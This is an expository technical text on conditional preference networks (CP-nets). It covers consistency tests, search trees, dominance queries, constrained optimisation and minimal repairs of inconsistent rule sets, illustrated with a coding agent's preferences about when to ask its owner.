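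The graph part of the test takes time proportional to the number of variables times the number of rules. For 100 variables and 500 rules, that is on the order of 50,000 steps, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

This running time assumes that the rules are locally consistent. Goldsmith and colleagues explain that when a complexity result assumes a property, it doesn't include the work of checking that property. For two-valued variables, checking local consistency takes time proportional to the number of variables times the square of the number of rules. That is about 25 million steps for the same 500 rules, which is still quick, but in general the check is coNP-complete.

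The difficulty comes from variables with many values. Suppose a variable for deployment time has 30 possible values, and a circle through all of them has three alternative rules for each of 29 steps and one unconditional rule for the last. The program must look for a situation in which at least one rule applies at every step, and there are about 69 trillion ways to choose one rule for each step. This search can be as hard as the satisfiability problem. A team whose variables have two or three values each won't have this problem.

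Rauer and colleagues (2025) prove these results but don't try them on real or random rule sets. They leave implementing the test and comparing it with Wilson's conditions to future work, so it is an open question how often a team's rules would pass.

### When a search tree exists

All these conditions are stricter than necessary for a search tree. Rauer and Basu (2026), in *On Sufficient Conditions for Consistency Checking in CP-theory Preferences*, found the exact condition, which had been an open problem for more than a decade. Suppose a tree has fixed some variables and must choose the next one. Call a variable *ready* (the paper says "rooted") if it meets two requirements:

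- Take all the rules about the variable whose conditions don't contradict the values fixed so far. Together, they must not rank its values in a circle.
- No other unfixed variable may outweigh it under a rule whose condition could still hold.

A tree that agrees with the rules exists if and only if, whenever any variables remain unfixed, at least one of them is ready, no matter which variables are already fixed or what their values are.

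One direction of the proof is constructive. If at least one variable is ready at every point, a program can build a tree by branching on a ready variable each time and ordering its values as the rules require.

The other direction uses the fact that a ready variable stays ready as other variables are fixed, because fixing more values can only rule out remaining rules. Suppose an agreeing tree exists and any selection of variables has been fixed. The branch that matches those values leads to a first unfixed variable. That variable was ready when the tree reached it, and every value fixed earlier on the branch is among the given values, so it is still ready.

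A program that builds a tree this way can therefore pick any ready variable at each step and never has to go back and try another. If no variable is ready at some step, no agreeing tree exists.

Wilson's strong condition makes a variable wait until the tree has fixed everything its preferences depend on. Under the exact condition, it waits only until the rules about it can no longer conflict. Adding a third rule to the two importance rules shows the difference:

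- large : ask > act [tests]
- small : full > quick [approach]
- ask : large > small

Every variable now depends on another, so Wilson's strong condition fails before the tree has fixed anything. The counting test fails because approach and tests still outweigh each other. But the set has only one rule about scope, and nothing outweighs scope, so scope is ready at the start. Once the tree has fixed scope, approach is ready for large changes and tests are ready for small ones. The tree drawn earlier already puts large changes first, so it agrees with all three rules.

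Rauer and Basu prove that deciding whether an agreeing tree exists is coNP-complete, so no fast test for the exact condition is known. The problem is in coNP because, if no agreeing tree exists, some set of fixed values leaves no variable ready, and a program can confirm this quickly by checking the remaining variables one at a time.

To show that the problem is as hard as any in coNP, they reuse a construction from Wilson's 2011 article. It resembles the earlier case of three departments whose priorities formed a circle, except that most of the priorities now have conditions. Start with a logical formula made up of m clauses, each of which requires at least one of three things to be true. Add m + 1 variables, Z₀ to Zₘ, with rules that do the following:

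- If a situation satisfies clause 1, Z₀ outweighs Z₁. If it satisfies clause 2, Z₁ outweighs Z₂, and so on up to Zₘ.
- In every situation, Zₘ outweighs Z₀.

If some situation satisfies all the clauses, the new variables outweigh each other in a circle there, so none of them is ready. Otherwise, the circle always has a gap, so some variable is always ready. An agreeing tree therefore exists exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and a fast test for trees would also be a fast test for satisfiability. Each new variable always has the same preferred value, so the rules are locally consistent, and the difficulty in this construction comes entirely from the importance statements.

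### Comparing the conditions

The strictest condition is full acyclicity, meaning local consistency and a dependency graph with no cycle. Any set that meets it is also context-uniformly acyclic, any context-uniformly acyclic set is strongly acyclic, and any strongly acyclic set has an agreeing search tree. The counting test is also more permissive than full acyclicity and stricter than the existence of a tree. But it neither implies Wilson's two conditions nor follows from them, as the examples show:

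| Condition | Difficulty of the test, given local consistency | Three ask-or-act rules | Two importance rules | The importance rules plus "ask : large > small" | Consistent ask-or-act rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully acyclic | polynomial time | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Context-uniformly acyclic | coNP-complete | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Strongly acyclic | coNP-complete | fail | pass | fail | fail |
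| Counting test | polynomial time | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Agreeing search tree | coNP-complete | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Consistent | PSPACE-complete | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The table follows the diagram in the 2025 paper. The counting test is a weaker requirement than full acyclicity, because every fully acyclic set passes it, and so do some sets that are not fully acyclic. The paper's introduction and diagram give this relation correctly, but one sentence in the paper mistakenly calls the counting test "stronger".

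Many consistent CP-nets fail even the exact condition for a search tree. Of the CP-nets for three two-valued variables counted earlier, 1,862 are consistent, but only 680 have an agreeing search tree and 488 have an acyclic dependency graph. In a complete CP-net, a variable can be at the top of an agreeing tree only if its preference never reverses. There are three choices for this variable and two orders for its values. Each half of the tree then needs one of the 12 two-variable CP-nets that have their own agreeing tree. This gives 3 × 2 × 12 × 12 = 864 combinations, and removing duplicates leaves 680 CP-nets.

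Search trees therefore prove the consistency of 192 networks that the plain graph test can't prove consistent. They still miss 1,182, nearly two-thirds of the consistent networks. These proportions treat all networks as equally likely, although real preferences make some more likely than others. Even so, they show that failing even the most permissive of these tests is weak evidence of a contradiction.

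### Fixing several variables at once

In the last column of the table, the team wants the agent either to ask about a large change or to make a small one alone. No search tree agrees with these rules, because the preferred value of each variable depends on the value of the other. If the tree branches on scope first, the rules require large to come first if the agent asks and small to come first if it acts alone. Branching on approach first causes the same problem.

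Rauer and Basu solve this with *k-variable trees*, in which each step fixes at most k variables and ranks the combinations of their values. An ordinary search tree has k = 1. With k = 2, the consistent ask-or-act rules need only one step, which ranks (large, ask) and (small, act) above (large, act) and (small, ask). The order within each pair doesn't matter. Any such ranking agrees with all four rules, so they are consistent.

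The inconsistent version still fails because its four combinations form a cycle, so no ranking of them can agree with the rules. Trees with k = 2 therefore distinguish the two versions, which none of the single-variable tests could do. Ranking scope and approach together has the same effect as merging them into one variable with four values, which Boutilier and colleagues had suggested for cyclic networks. But only the proof uses this joint ranking, so the team doesn't have to rewrite its rules.

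Much as with a single variable, a group of variables is ready when the rules that could still apply do not rank the group's combinations of values in a cycle and no unfixed variable outside the group outweighs one inside it. A k-variable tree exists exactly when some group of at most k variables is always ready.

Any set of rules that passes with one value of k also passes with every larger value. When k equals the number of variables, the tree can rank all the outcomes in one step. Such a tree exists exactly when the rules are consistent, so the test no longer rejects any consistent set, but it is then the full consistency check.

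For any fixed k, the test is coNP-complete. Confirming that the rules fail the test means checking every group of up to k variables at the point where none is ready. With 20 variables, there are 20 groups for k = 1, 210 for k = 2 and 21,699 for k = 5. Each group of five two-valued variables has 32 combinations of values. The work grows too fast for large k, and Rauer and Basu consider the test most practical when k is small.

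Rauer and Basu prove that for every k, some consistent set of rules passes with k + 1 but not with k. Their construction fits a situation that engineers might meet, in which three services exchange files and an agent can move each one from an old format to a new one. The new format is better for a service if at least one of the others uses it. Otherwise the old one is better, because a service that moved alone couldn't exchange files with anyone.

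Nine rules can express these preferences, and they are consistent. If one service uses the new format, an improving flip leads to either none or two using it. If two use it, an improving flip can lead only to all three using it. No improving flip leads away from all three services using the same format.

No tree that fixes fewer than three variables at a time agrees with these rules. For example, a tree that fixes the formats of services A and B first must rank "A new, B old" against "both old" before the format of C is fixed. If C uses the old format, "both old" is better, because A would otherwise be alone on the new one. If C uses the new format, "A new, B old" is better. No single order is right in both cases. The same problem arises with more services, so ten services need k = 10.

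The dependency graph determines how large k has to be. Each group of mutually dependent variables can be one step in the tree, with the groups taken in an order that follows the arrows between them. If the rules are consistent, this always works, so k never has to exceed the size of the largest group. For the ten services, the single step ranks 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, which takes almost no time. Thirty services that all depended on each other would have more than a billion combinations.

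## Choosing an outcome with the rules

An agent can use its rules to find the best outcome overall, decide which of two outcomes is better, or find the best available outcome. For a complete, acyclic CP-net, finding the best outcome overall takes almost no time. Comparing two outcomes can be very hard, and finding the best available outcome often requires such comparisons.

### The best outcome overall

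In their 2004 paper, Boutilier and colleagues find the best outcome with a *forward sweep*. A program goes through the variables, parents before children, and gives each one its best value in light of the values it has already chosen. On the agent's five-rule CP-net, the sweep takes three steps:

| Variable | Rule that applies | Value chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | small > large | small |
| Approach | small : act > ask | act |
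| Tests | act : full > quick | full |

The result is (small, act, full). With 20 variables the sweep takes 20 steps, although there are over a million outcomes.

Changing each variable to its best value, in the same order, turns any other outcome into this one. Every change is an improving flip, so this outcome dominates all the others. For example, (large, ask, quick) becomes (small, ask, quick), then (small, act, quick), then (small, act, full).

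The sweep also works when some values are already fixed. If a task requires a large change, the program starts with "large" and arrives at (large, ask, quick). The medical-record display mentioned earlier works this way. When a viewer zooms in on a quarter of the CT scan, the program keeps that choice fixed and sweeps again, replacing a processed version of the recent X-ray with the plain one. If she then hides this X-ray, the next sweep also hides the previous year's X-ray and shows the old notes instead.

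Gaps in the tables can leave several undominated outcomes. A diner who has no preference about wine with fish soup has two best dinners, one with each wine. The sweep then has to branch, but finding each further undominated outcome takes only one more pass through the variables. There may be a great many of these outcomes, since all million would be undominated if all 20 tables were empty.

When variables depend on each other in a circle, no order puts every variable after its parents. *Constraint-Based Preferential Optimization* shows that the undominated outcomes of such a CP-net are the solutions of a set of hard constraints, which an outcome either meets or fails. For two-valued variables, "large : ask > act" becomes "if the change is large, the agent asks". The consistent ask-or-act rules have two solutions, (large, ask) and (small, act), while the inconsistent version has none. Ordinary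 constraint solvers can search for these solutions, but may take a long time in the worst case.

### When the best outcome is unavailable

Suppose the company forbids (small, act, full) but allows the other seven outcomes. The sweep chooses one value at a time, so it can't account for a ban on a combination. Every other outcome can reach the forbidden one by improving flips, and the last outcome before it on any such path differs from it in one variable. The best allowed outcome is therefore (large, act, full), (small, ask, full) or (small, act, quick), and the agent has to compare these three.

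Comparing (large, act, full) with (small, act, quick) takes a chain of four flips:

1. For a large change, asking is better, which gives (large, ask, full).
2. If the agent asks, quick tests are better, which gives (large, ask, quick).
3. Small is better than large, which gives (small, ask, quick).
4. For a small change, acting alone is better, which gives (small, act, quick).

The agent acts alone in both the first outcome and the last, but the chain has to switch to asking and back because quick tests are better than full ones only when the agent asks. A shorter chain leads from (small, ask, full) through (small, ask, quick) to (small, act, quick), so (small, act, quick) is the best outcome still allowed.

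A person can find these detours by hand when there are three variables, but with 50, a program may have to try an enormous number of them before concluding that no chain exists.

### What a comparison costs

The amount of computation depends on the shape of the dependency graph. If every variable has at most one parent, the graph is a tree (or several separate trees), and Boutilier and colleagues give a method that never backtracks. The program sets aside any variables at the bottom of the tree that already have their target values. It then flips the lowest remaining variable that can improve, and repeats. On the example above, this method produces the four flips listed.

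In a tree of n two-valued variables, no variable needs to flip more than n times, so 20 variables need at most 400 flips in total. Some comparisons need a number of flips that grows as n². *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (2013) nevertheless reduced the time for a yes-or-no answer to linear in n, which is possible because a program can answer without listing the flips.

When a variable has more than one parent, flipping the wrong variable can lead to a dead end. For evening clothes, Susan always prefers black to white for the jacket and trousers, and she prefers a red shirt if those two match and a white shirt if they don't. Suppose a program has to check whether a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt are better than a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt. Starting from the second outfit, it can change the jacket to black and then the shirt to white, which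 proves that the first is better. But if it changes the trousers to black first, it can't reach the first outfit, because changing them back to white would never be an improvement.

For two-valued variables with complete tables, the known results are:

| Shape of the dependency graph | Difficulty of comparing two outcomes |
|---|---|
| Tree | linear time |
| No loops even if arrow directions are ignored (a polytree) | polynomial time, if the number of parents has a fixed limit |
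| At most one directed path between any two variables | NP-complete |
| Any acyclic graph | NP-hard, and possibly harder |
| Graphs that may contain cycles | PSPACE-complete |

Polynomial-time comparison can still be slow, and the bound for polytrees grows as the seventh power of n when variables have up to two parents. In the NP-complete case, limiting the number of parents doesn't help much. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) proves that comparison is NP-hard even when no variable has more than three parents; the earlier proof had to allow six. It also lists as an open question whether comparison is in NP for every acyclic CP-net.

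Programs can still avoid much of the search. One technique checks separately whether any series of rules could take each variable from its starting value to its target. If Susan's trousers would have to go from black to white, the answer is "no", whatever the jacket and shirt. Another technique stops flipping the variables at the bottom of the graph once they match the target. *Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets* (Laing, Thwaites and Gosling, 2017) gives each outcome a number that respects the preference order, so a search can discard outcomes whose numbers are already too high to lead to the target. The paper reports that this worked better in experiments than the existing techniques.

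### Optimising under hard constraints

An agent usually needs to find a good available outcome more than it needs to rank two arbitrary ones. *Preference-based Constrained Optimization with CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2003) keeps the constraints on which outcomes are available separate from the preferences, partly because different people know them. A manufacturer knows which parts fit together, while a customer knows what she wants. Similarly, the engineers who run a code repository know which changes they accept, and the agent's owner knows which changes she prefers.

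Their method extends the forward sweep to a search. The program takes parents before children and tries better values first, but it backs up whenever the constraints rule out the values chosen so far. Suppose small changes go straight into the live product, which accepts only approved and fully tested ones, while large changes go to an experimental branch that accepts anything. Five of the eight outcomes are then available. The search proceeds as follows:

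1. It tries a small change without asking, which the constraints forbid.
2. It tries a small change with approval and quick tests, which they also forbid.
3. It reaches (small, ask, full), which is available, and keeps it.
4. It moves on to large changes and reaches (large, ask, quick). The first outcome doesn't dominate this one, so the program keeps both.
5. It rejects the other three large changes because (large, ask, quick) dominates them.

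The first available outcome the search finds is undominated among the available ones, because the search visits outcomes from best to worst in a ranking that agrees with all the rules. Any available outcome that dominated it would have been found earlier. For the same reason, the program never has to withdraw an outcome it has kept, so its owner can stop it at any time and use what it has found.

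An agent that needs only one good option can therefore stop at step 3 without comparing any outcomes. Boutilier and colleagues conclude that finding one is, in a sense, no harder than satisfying the constraints alone. Finding every undominated outcome takes more computation, because the program may have to compare each new candidate with all the outcomes it has kept. The number of kept outcomes can be exponential in the number of variables (*Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences*).

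### Upper approximations

When exact dominance comparisons take too much computation, a program can sometimes use a relation that is easier to compute. An *upper approximation* holds wherever dominance holds and may also hold elsewhere. If it doesn't hold between two outcomes, the program can conclude that the first doesn't dominate the second, but if it does hold, the first may or may not dominate the second.

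Boutilier and colleagues had already described a test of this kind for acyclic CP-nets. It finds each variable that differs between two outcomes but whose ancestors all have the same values in both. If the first outcome has the better value of any such variable, the second can't dominate it. The test takes linear time and is enough to sort products without placing any product below one that it dominates. Sorting 1,000 products with 20 variables takes on the order of 20 million steps.

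More general approximations use search trees. If one outcome dominates another, every tree that agrees with the rules ranks the first above the second. A program can therefore take a set of such trees and answer "yes" to whether one outcome dominates another only if all of them rank it higher. Adding trees can reduce the number of false "yes" answers but never increase it.

The 2025 paper by Rauer and colleagues defines such a relation for any set of rules that passes their counting test. To decide whether outcome A ranks above outcome B, a program does the following:

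1. It lists the variables on which A and B differ.
2. It removes from the list any variable that comes after another listed one in the graph that remains after the counting test.
3. For each variable still on the list, it finds the better value. It uses the values that A and B share for the variables that come before this one in the graph. Where the counting test dropped an arrow, it assumes the one parent value that the rules mention.
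4. It ranks A above B if A has the better value of every variable on the list.

For 20 variables and 60 rules, the paper's worst-case bound comes to about 1.4 million steps. The paper's worked example has the same form as two of the ask-or-act rules:

- large : ask > act
- act : large > small

These rules put (large, ask) above (large, act), and (large, act) above (small, act). No rule ranks (small, ask) against anything. But the counting test drops both arrows, so the relation ranks approaches as if the change were large and scopes as if the agent were acting alone. It therefore places (small, ask) below (large, ask) and above (small, act). An agent that treated the test's "yes" as a preference would ask about every small change, although its owner only said to ask about large ones.

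The example also shows why an upper approximation finds only some of the undominated outcomes. Both (large, ask) and (small, ask) are undominated under the rules, but only (large, ask) is undominated in the approximation. The rankings that the approximation adds can remove outcomes from the undominated set but never add any. At least one always remains, so the method is safe for an agent that needs a single good option. It is less suitable for showing a person all her options, because it may omit the one she would have chosen. *Constraint-Based Preferential Optimization* proposes an approximation with the opposite error, which weakens the ordering and returns a larger set.

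Rauer and Basu defined a stronger relation in 2026 for any set of rules that has an agreeing search tree. It ranks A above B exactly when every agreeing tree does. The program can check this without building the trees. A variable is ready when its remaining rules can't conflict and no unfixed variable outweighs it. The program fixes each ready variable on which A and B agree, and repeats until no more of these become ready. A ranks higher if the remaining rules then favour A's value for every ready variable on which A and B differ.

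Their four-variable example, put in the agent's terms, has these rules:

- small > large
- small : ask > act [tests]
- large : ask > act
- full > quick [delivery]
- today > tomorrow

According to Rauer and Basu, all the earlier approximations would compare (small, act, full, today) with (large, ask, full, tomorrow) by scope alone and rank the small change higher. These approximations put scope first because the rules about approach mention it, even though asking is better for both sizes of change.

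Under the newer relation, a tree could branch on either scope or approach first, because the rules about approach can't conflict. The first outcome has the better scope and the second has the better approach, so the relation leaves them unranked. Delivery doesn't affect the result, because the tests outweigh delivery, and asking outweighs the tests for small changes. "Unranked" is correct in this direction, because the large change can't improve into the small one when no rule allows a change from asking to acting alone and no rule lists approach as less important.

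The newer relation ranks only pairs that the earlier tree-based ones also rank, but it can still give a false "yes". In the agent's five-rule CP-net, only scope is ready at the start, so every agreeing tree puts all the small changes above all the large ones. The relation therefore ranks (small, ask, full) above (large, ask, quick), which is the only pair the rules leave unranked.

Checking that an agreeing tree exists can also be difficult in practice, because the check is coNP-complete, even though the relation itself can be computed in polynomial time. For two-valued variables with plain-list conditions, a team can avoid this check by running the counting test first, because any set of rules that passes has an agreeing tree.

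### The top k outcomes

An agent may want fallbacks in case its first choice fails. Rauer and colleagues describe how to find the top k outcomes, where k is a small number such as three or ten. The program builds an agreeing search tree, following the best branch to its end before going back for the next best, and stops after k outcomes. Finding ten outcomes over 20 variables requires at most 200 branching points.

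For the five-rule CP-net, the top three outcomes are (small, act, full), (small, act, quick) and (small, ask, quick). The first dominates the other two, so a list of undominated outcomes would leave them out. An agent needs them if, for example, the full tests turn out to be unavailable and it has to run quick ones instead.

The list gives the top k outcomes in one ranking that agrees with the rules, but other rankings may agree with them too. In this example, (small, ask, full) comes fourth, but a different ranking would put (large, ask, quick) there without breaking any rule. With fewer rules, the whole list can depend on which ranking is used. Under the two importance rules from the discussion of search trees, asking outweighs the tests when the change is large, and the tests outweigh asking when it is small. The tree drawn for those rules put large changes first, so its top four outcomes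 are all large changes, but an equally valid tree would put four small changes at the top.

### Acting on unranked options

The two importance rules rank only eight of the 28 pairs of outcomes. The tree ranks all 28, so a program that uses it to make decisions adds 20 preferences that nobody stated. Sixteen of them put a large change above a small one, which has the same effect as this rule:

large > small [approach, tests]

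The added rule would make the size of a change outweigh everything else about it. A designer might never notice this preference, because it comes from the order in which the program lists the values. If the program sorts values alphabetically, "large" comes before "small", and an agent that makes 50 choices a week may choose the large change every time.

If both options are undominated, the rules permit either one, and which one the agent takes may not matter for a single unimportant choice. A random choice at least avoids a permanent bias. But a series of permitted choices can leave the agent with something worse than it started with. Suppose full tests are better than quick ones, and delivery today is better than tomorrow, which is better than next month. The agent plans full tests with delivery tomorrow. It could switch to quick tests with delivery today, and then to full tests with delivery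 next month, because the rules leave both pairs unranked. The final plan has the same tests as the first but later delivery, so the first plan dominates it.

The agent can avoid this by remembering the options it has given up and refusing any option that one of them dominates. It would then reject full tests next month because it had already given up full tests tomorrow. An upper approximation can help with the comparisons this requires. If it returns "no" for every remembered option, the new option is safe. If it returns "yes" for any of them, the agent has to make an exact comparison or risk refusing a safe option.

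A team may prefer a fixed default, such as choosing the option that is easiest to undo. It would be better to write this default as a rule than to leave it in the tie-breaking code, because a consistency check only covers preferences in the rules and would miss a contradiction between the code and an existing rule. Writing out the condition also makes it easier to notice if the default applies to more cases than the team intended.

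The remaining possibility is to ask the owner. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* proposes asking her, before the agent makes any choices, which variable matters more in every pair that the CP-net leaves unordered. If her answers are consistent, they give a complete ranking of the outcomes, and a program can find the best available one without comparing outcomes with each other. The method asks only about the unordered pairs, because a full ordering from the owner could conflict with the priority that parents already have over their children. The paper acknowledges that this makes elicitation harder. Twenty variables with no dependencies would need up to 190 answers, and an owner who had never thought about most of these tradeoffs might make up her answers.

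An agent could instead wait until it faces an unranked choice that matters, then describe both outcomes in full and ask its owner which she prefers. She answers one question and doesn't have to decide which variable matters more in general. If she prefers quick tests today to full tests tomorrow, the agent should record only that comparison. Recording "delivery outweighs tests" would also commit her to quick tests whenever they made delivery any earlier, including in cases she has never considered.

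## Repairing an inconsistent set of rules

Discarding rules can always restore consistency, because an empty set of rules has no cycles. The aim is to discard as little as possible. Rauer and colleagues (2026) define two versions of this problem. One minimizes the number of rules discarded, and the other minimizes the number of arrows the preference graph loses. The two can give different answers because one rule may produce thousands of arrows, and several rules may produce the same arrow.

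Their example has five rules about two variables. In the agent's terms, the rules are:

| | Rule | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ask > act [scope] | from both outcomes with "act" to both with "ask" (four arrows) |
| 2 | large : ask > act | (large, act) → (large, ask), which rule 1 also produces |
| 3 | act : large > small | (small, act) → (large, act) |
| 4 | small > large | (large, act) → (small, act) and (large, ask) → (small, ask) |
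| 5 | act > ask | (large, ask) → (large, act) and (small, ask) → (small, act) |

Rules 3 and 4 contradict each other whenever the agent acts alone, and rule 5 contradicts both rule 1 and rule 2. The smallest repairs therefore discard two rules, either 3 and 5 or 4 and 5. The first repair removes three of the nine arrows and the second removes four, so only the first minimizes both the number of rules discarded and the number of arrows lost.

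The two repairs also give the agent different aims. Without rules 3 and 5, its best outcome is to ask about a small change. Without rules 4 and 5, it has no preference between asking about a small change and asking about a large one.

Rauer and colleagues call the first repair the only one that loses the fewest arrows. But by their definition, a repair that also discards rule 2 loses the same number, because rule 1 still produces rule 2's only arrow. A program that counts only arrows can therefore discard harmless rules.

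### Why deleting single arrows is not a repair

A well-known problem in graph theory, the minimum feedback arc set problem, asks for the fewest arrows whose removal leaves a graph without cycles. In the example, a program could delete these three:

- (small, ask) → (small, act)
- (large, act) → (small, act)
- (large, act) → (large, ask)

The other six arrows contain no cycle, but no subset of the five rules produces exactly those six. Keeping rule 4 would bring back its missing arrow, but dropping it would also remove its other arrow, which is one of the six. Rules 1 and 5 have the same problem.

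Rewriting the rules more narrowly only partly helps. Rule 4 could become "ask : small > large", which produces only the remaining arrow. But the arrow from (large, act) to (small, ask) changes both variables, so only "ask > act [scope]" or "small > large [approach]" could produce it, and each would also bring back a deleted arrow.

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* represents preferences as arrows between options and looks for the complete ranking that needs the fewest edits. Deleting arrows makes more sense when every comparison is a separate statement. With conditional rules, this would produce a list of exceptions to the rules, which for 20 variables could have many thousands of entries, too many for anyone to check.

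### Finding a smallest repair

Rauer and colleagues express the search as an *integer program*, which means minimising a sum of whole-number variables under linear constraints. Each rule k has a variable tₖ, which is 1 if the program discards the rule and 0 if it keeps it. Each arrow j has a variable sⱼ, which is 1 if the arrow goes. To discard the fewest rules, the solver minimises the sum of all the tₖ under two kinds of constraint:

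- For every cycle, the sⱼ of its arrows add up to at least 1, so every cycle loses an arrow.
- For every arrow j and every rule k that produces it, sⱼ ≤ tₖ, so an arrow can go only if all the rules behind it go.

To lose the fewest arrows, the solver minimises the sum of the sⱼ instead. This needs another constraint, because discarding a rule removes all its arrows and, without the constraint, the solver could count only the arrows it had to remove to break cycles. For each arrow, the solver must therefore pick one of the rules behind it and set sⱼ equal to that rule's tₖ. Since sⱼ also can't exceed the tₖ of any other rule behind the arrow, it equals the smallest of these tₖ, and so is 1 exactly when every rule behind the arrow is discarded.

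A graph can have exponentially many cycles, so listing them all is often impossible. The program therefore adds them as it finds them:

1. Search the preference graph and collect some cycles.
2. Solve the integer program for the cycles collected so far.
3. Remove the arrows that disappear with the discarded rules, and search again.
4. If there is still a cycle, add it to the collection and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

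In the five-rule example, the first search might find four cycles that all use an arrow from rule 5. Discarding rule 5 breaks all four, but the next search finds that rules 3 and 4 still lead from (large, act) to (small, act) and back. The solver then has to discard one of those two as well.

The final answer is a smallest repair even if the program has collected only a few of the cycles. It is a repair because it leaves no cycle in the graph. No repair is smaller, because every repair must break the collected cycles, and nothing smaller than the final answer does. In the worst case, however, each round adds only one cycle and the number of rounds is exponential.

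Rauer and colleagues prove that both repair problems are NP-complete. The problems are at least as hard as the feedback arc set problem, because discarding rules is the same as deleting arrows when each arrow has its own rule. One variable with a value for each node of the graph is enough to write such rules. The problems are in NP because a program can check a proposed repair by searching the graph once.

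In this result, the problem's size is the size of the preference graph, which has 2^n outcomes for n two-valued variables. If size is instead the length of the rules, even confirming a repair is hard, because it requires a full consistency check of the remaining rules.

### How much the repairs discarded

The test sets were the merged ones described earlier, each made from three random, consistent CP-nets. Rauer and colleagues also turned these into CP-theories by adding less important variables to some of the rules. They ran the repairs on a laptop processor with a free solver, using three sets of each size:

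| Type and number of variables | Rules in the merged set | Discarded when minimising rules | Discarded when minimising lost arrows | Time when minimising rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-nets, 3 | 18–21 | 3–8 | 10–11 | about 0.01 seconds |
| CP-nets, 5 | 83–91 | 22–26 | 26–46 | about 0.1 seconds |
| CP-nets, 7 | 278–281 | 85–95 | 122–149 | 2–3 seconds |
| CP-nets, 9 | 468–476 | 158–174 | 256–296 | 66–86 seconds |
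| CP-theories, 7 | 278–281 | 98–106 | 137–171 | 18–41 seconds |

With nine variables, even the smallest repair discarded about a third of the rules and nearly half of the arrows. The paper reports CP-theories only up to seven variables. Repairing one of those sets while aiming to lose the fewest arrows took 448 seconds.

On average, discarding the fewest rules lost 1.06 times as many arrows as necessary for CP-nets and 1.3 times as many for CP-theories. Losing the fewest arrows meant discarding 1.61 times as many rules as necessary for CP-nets and 1.56 times as many for CP-theories. Some of these extra rules were redundant, like rule 2 in the example. When the solver broke ties by the number of rules discarded, that number fell from 256–296 to 202–219 for repairs with nine variables. Rauer and colleagues conclude that discarding the fewest rules balances the two aims adequately.

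Choosing which rules to discard was also much faster than choosing which single arrows to discard. With nine variables, solving the feedback arc set problem took over 10,000 seconds, while finding the rules whose removal lost the fewest arrows took at most 81 seconds. One likely reason is that two opposed rules create many copies of the same cycle, and discarding one rule breaks every copy.

The figures for lost arrows also show a weakness in that aim. Nine two-valued variables give 2,304 pairs of outcomes that differ in one variable, and a consistent set of plain rules can keep at most one arrow for each pair. In one run, the merged graph had 4,024 arrows, so any repair had to lose at least 1,720, which is the number the solver lost. The solver lost only the minimum in all 21 CP-net runs. But keeping one person's complete CP-net and discarding every rule that isn't in it would also lose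 1,720. By this measure, letting one person decide everything is as good as any compromise. Rauer and colleagues list fairness to everyone involved as a subject for later work.

These results show that repair is feasible for small sets, but random networks are weak evidence of how much a real team would lose. The method also needs the whole preference graph, so it can't handle many variables. One alternative is to repair the dependency graph until the rules meet one of the sufficient conditions. This is faster but usually discards more than necessary. For example, a program would have to discard two of the four ask-or-act rules to make their dependency graph acyclic, even in the version that was already consistent. For plain rules, repairing each group of mutually dependent variables separately would discard less.

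### The choice between equally small repairs

The inconsistent ask-or-act rules form a single cycle of four arrows, so discarding any one of them is enough:

| Discarded rule | Best outcome afterwards | Worst outcome afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| large : ask > act | (large, act) | (large, ask) |
| ask : small > large | (large, ask) | (small, ask) |
| small : act > ask | (small, ask) | (small, act) |
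| act : large > small | (small, act) | (large, act) |

Each repair discards one rule and loses one arrow, so the repairs tie on both measures. Which one the solver returns may depend on the order of the rules in a file, yet the choice determines what the agent will try to do. If the solver discards the first rule, the best-ranked outcome is a large change that nobody has approved, and the worst-ranked is asking about a large change.

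Discarding a rule also doesn't leave the agent neutral about the choice that the rule covered. Suppose the team drops "act : large > small". The other three rules together rank (small, act) above (large, act), by way of the two outcomes with "ask", so the agent now prefers small changes when it acts alone, which is the opposite of what the rule's proposer wanted.

One repair may discard fewer rules than another because of how people happened to write them. Suppose one engineer writes "large : ask > act", while another writes the opposite preference as two rules, one for full tests and one for quick tests. Discarding the fewest rules removes the first engineer's rule, because the second engineer wrote two rules where one would have been enough.

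Counting arrows has a different bias, which is against exceptions. Suppose an agent with 20 two-valued variables has these two rules:

- act > ask
- production database : ask > act

The general rule produces 524,288 arrows and the exception produces 262,144, so the repair that loses the fewest arrows always discards the exception. A person would more likely narrow the general rule to changes that don't touch the production database. This also loses 262,144 arrows, but it keeps the exception. Neither version of the repair problem allows this change, because both only permit discarding whole rules. Rauer and colleagues say they are working on repairs that alter rules instead.

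Their general definition lets a designer give any set of rules its own cost. A team could assign a very high cost to discarding the rule about asking before large changes, or forbid the solver to discard it. That would exclude the first repair in the table, but the other three would still tie. Someone who knows what the agent is for would also have to set the costs.

### Priorities and preference revision

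The team can also rank the rules by importance. A program then starts with an empty set and adds the rules from most to least important, skipping any rule that would complete a cycle. If the team ranks "large : ask > act" first and "act : large > small" last, the program accepts the first three ask-or-act rules and skips the last. Under the accepted rules, the best outcome is a small change made without asking.

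This makes the choice explicit, but it may discard more rules than necessary. In the five-rule example, suppose the team ranks rule 5 ("act > ask") first and rule 3 ("act : large > small") second. The program then has to skip the other three, although discarding two would have been enough. It also has to check consistency each time it considers a rule.

Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, study a similar method for the case where a new preference arrives from an authoritative source. ("AGM" refers to Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who founded the formal theory of how to revise beliefs.) Suppose someone ranks item 1 above item 2 and item 2 above item 3, and then learns that item 3 must rank above item 1. The new preference always stays, so one of the old comparisons has to go:

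- If the comparison of 1 with 2 matters more, the new ranking is 3, 1, 2.
- If the comparison of 2 with 3 matters more, it is 2, 3, 1.
- If they matter equally, both go, and only "3 above 1" remains.

Haret and Wallner state conditions that any sensible revision should meet, without trying to say which result is right. For example, the result should contain only the new preference, old comparisons and what follows from these, and it should keep every old comparison that doesn't conflict with the new one. They then prove that a procedure meeting all their conditions behaves as though it followed a ranking of the old comparisons. The conditions ensure that the choices are coherent, but the ranking has to come from another source.

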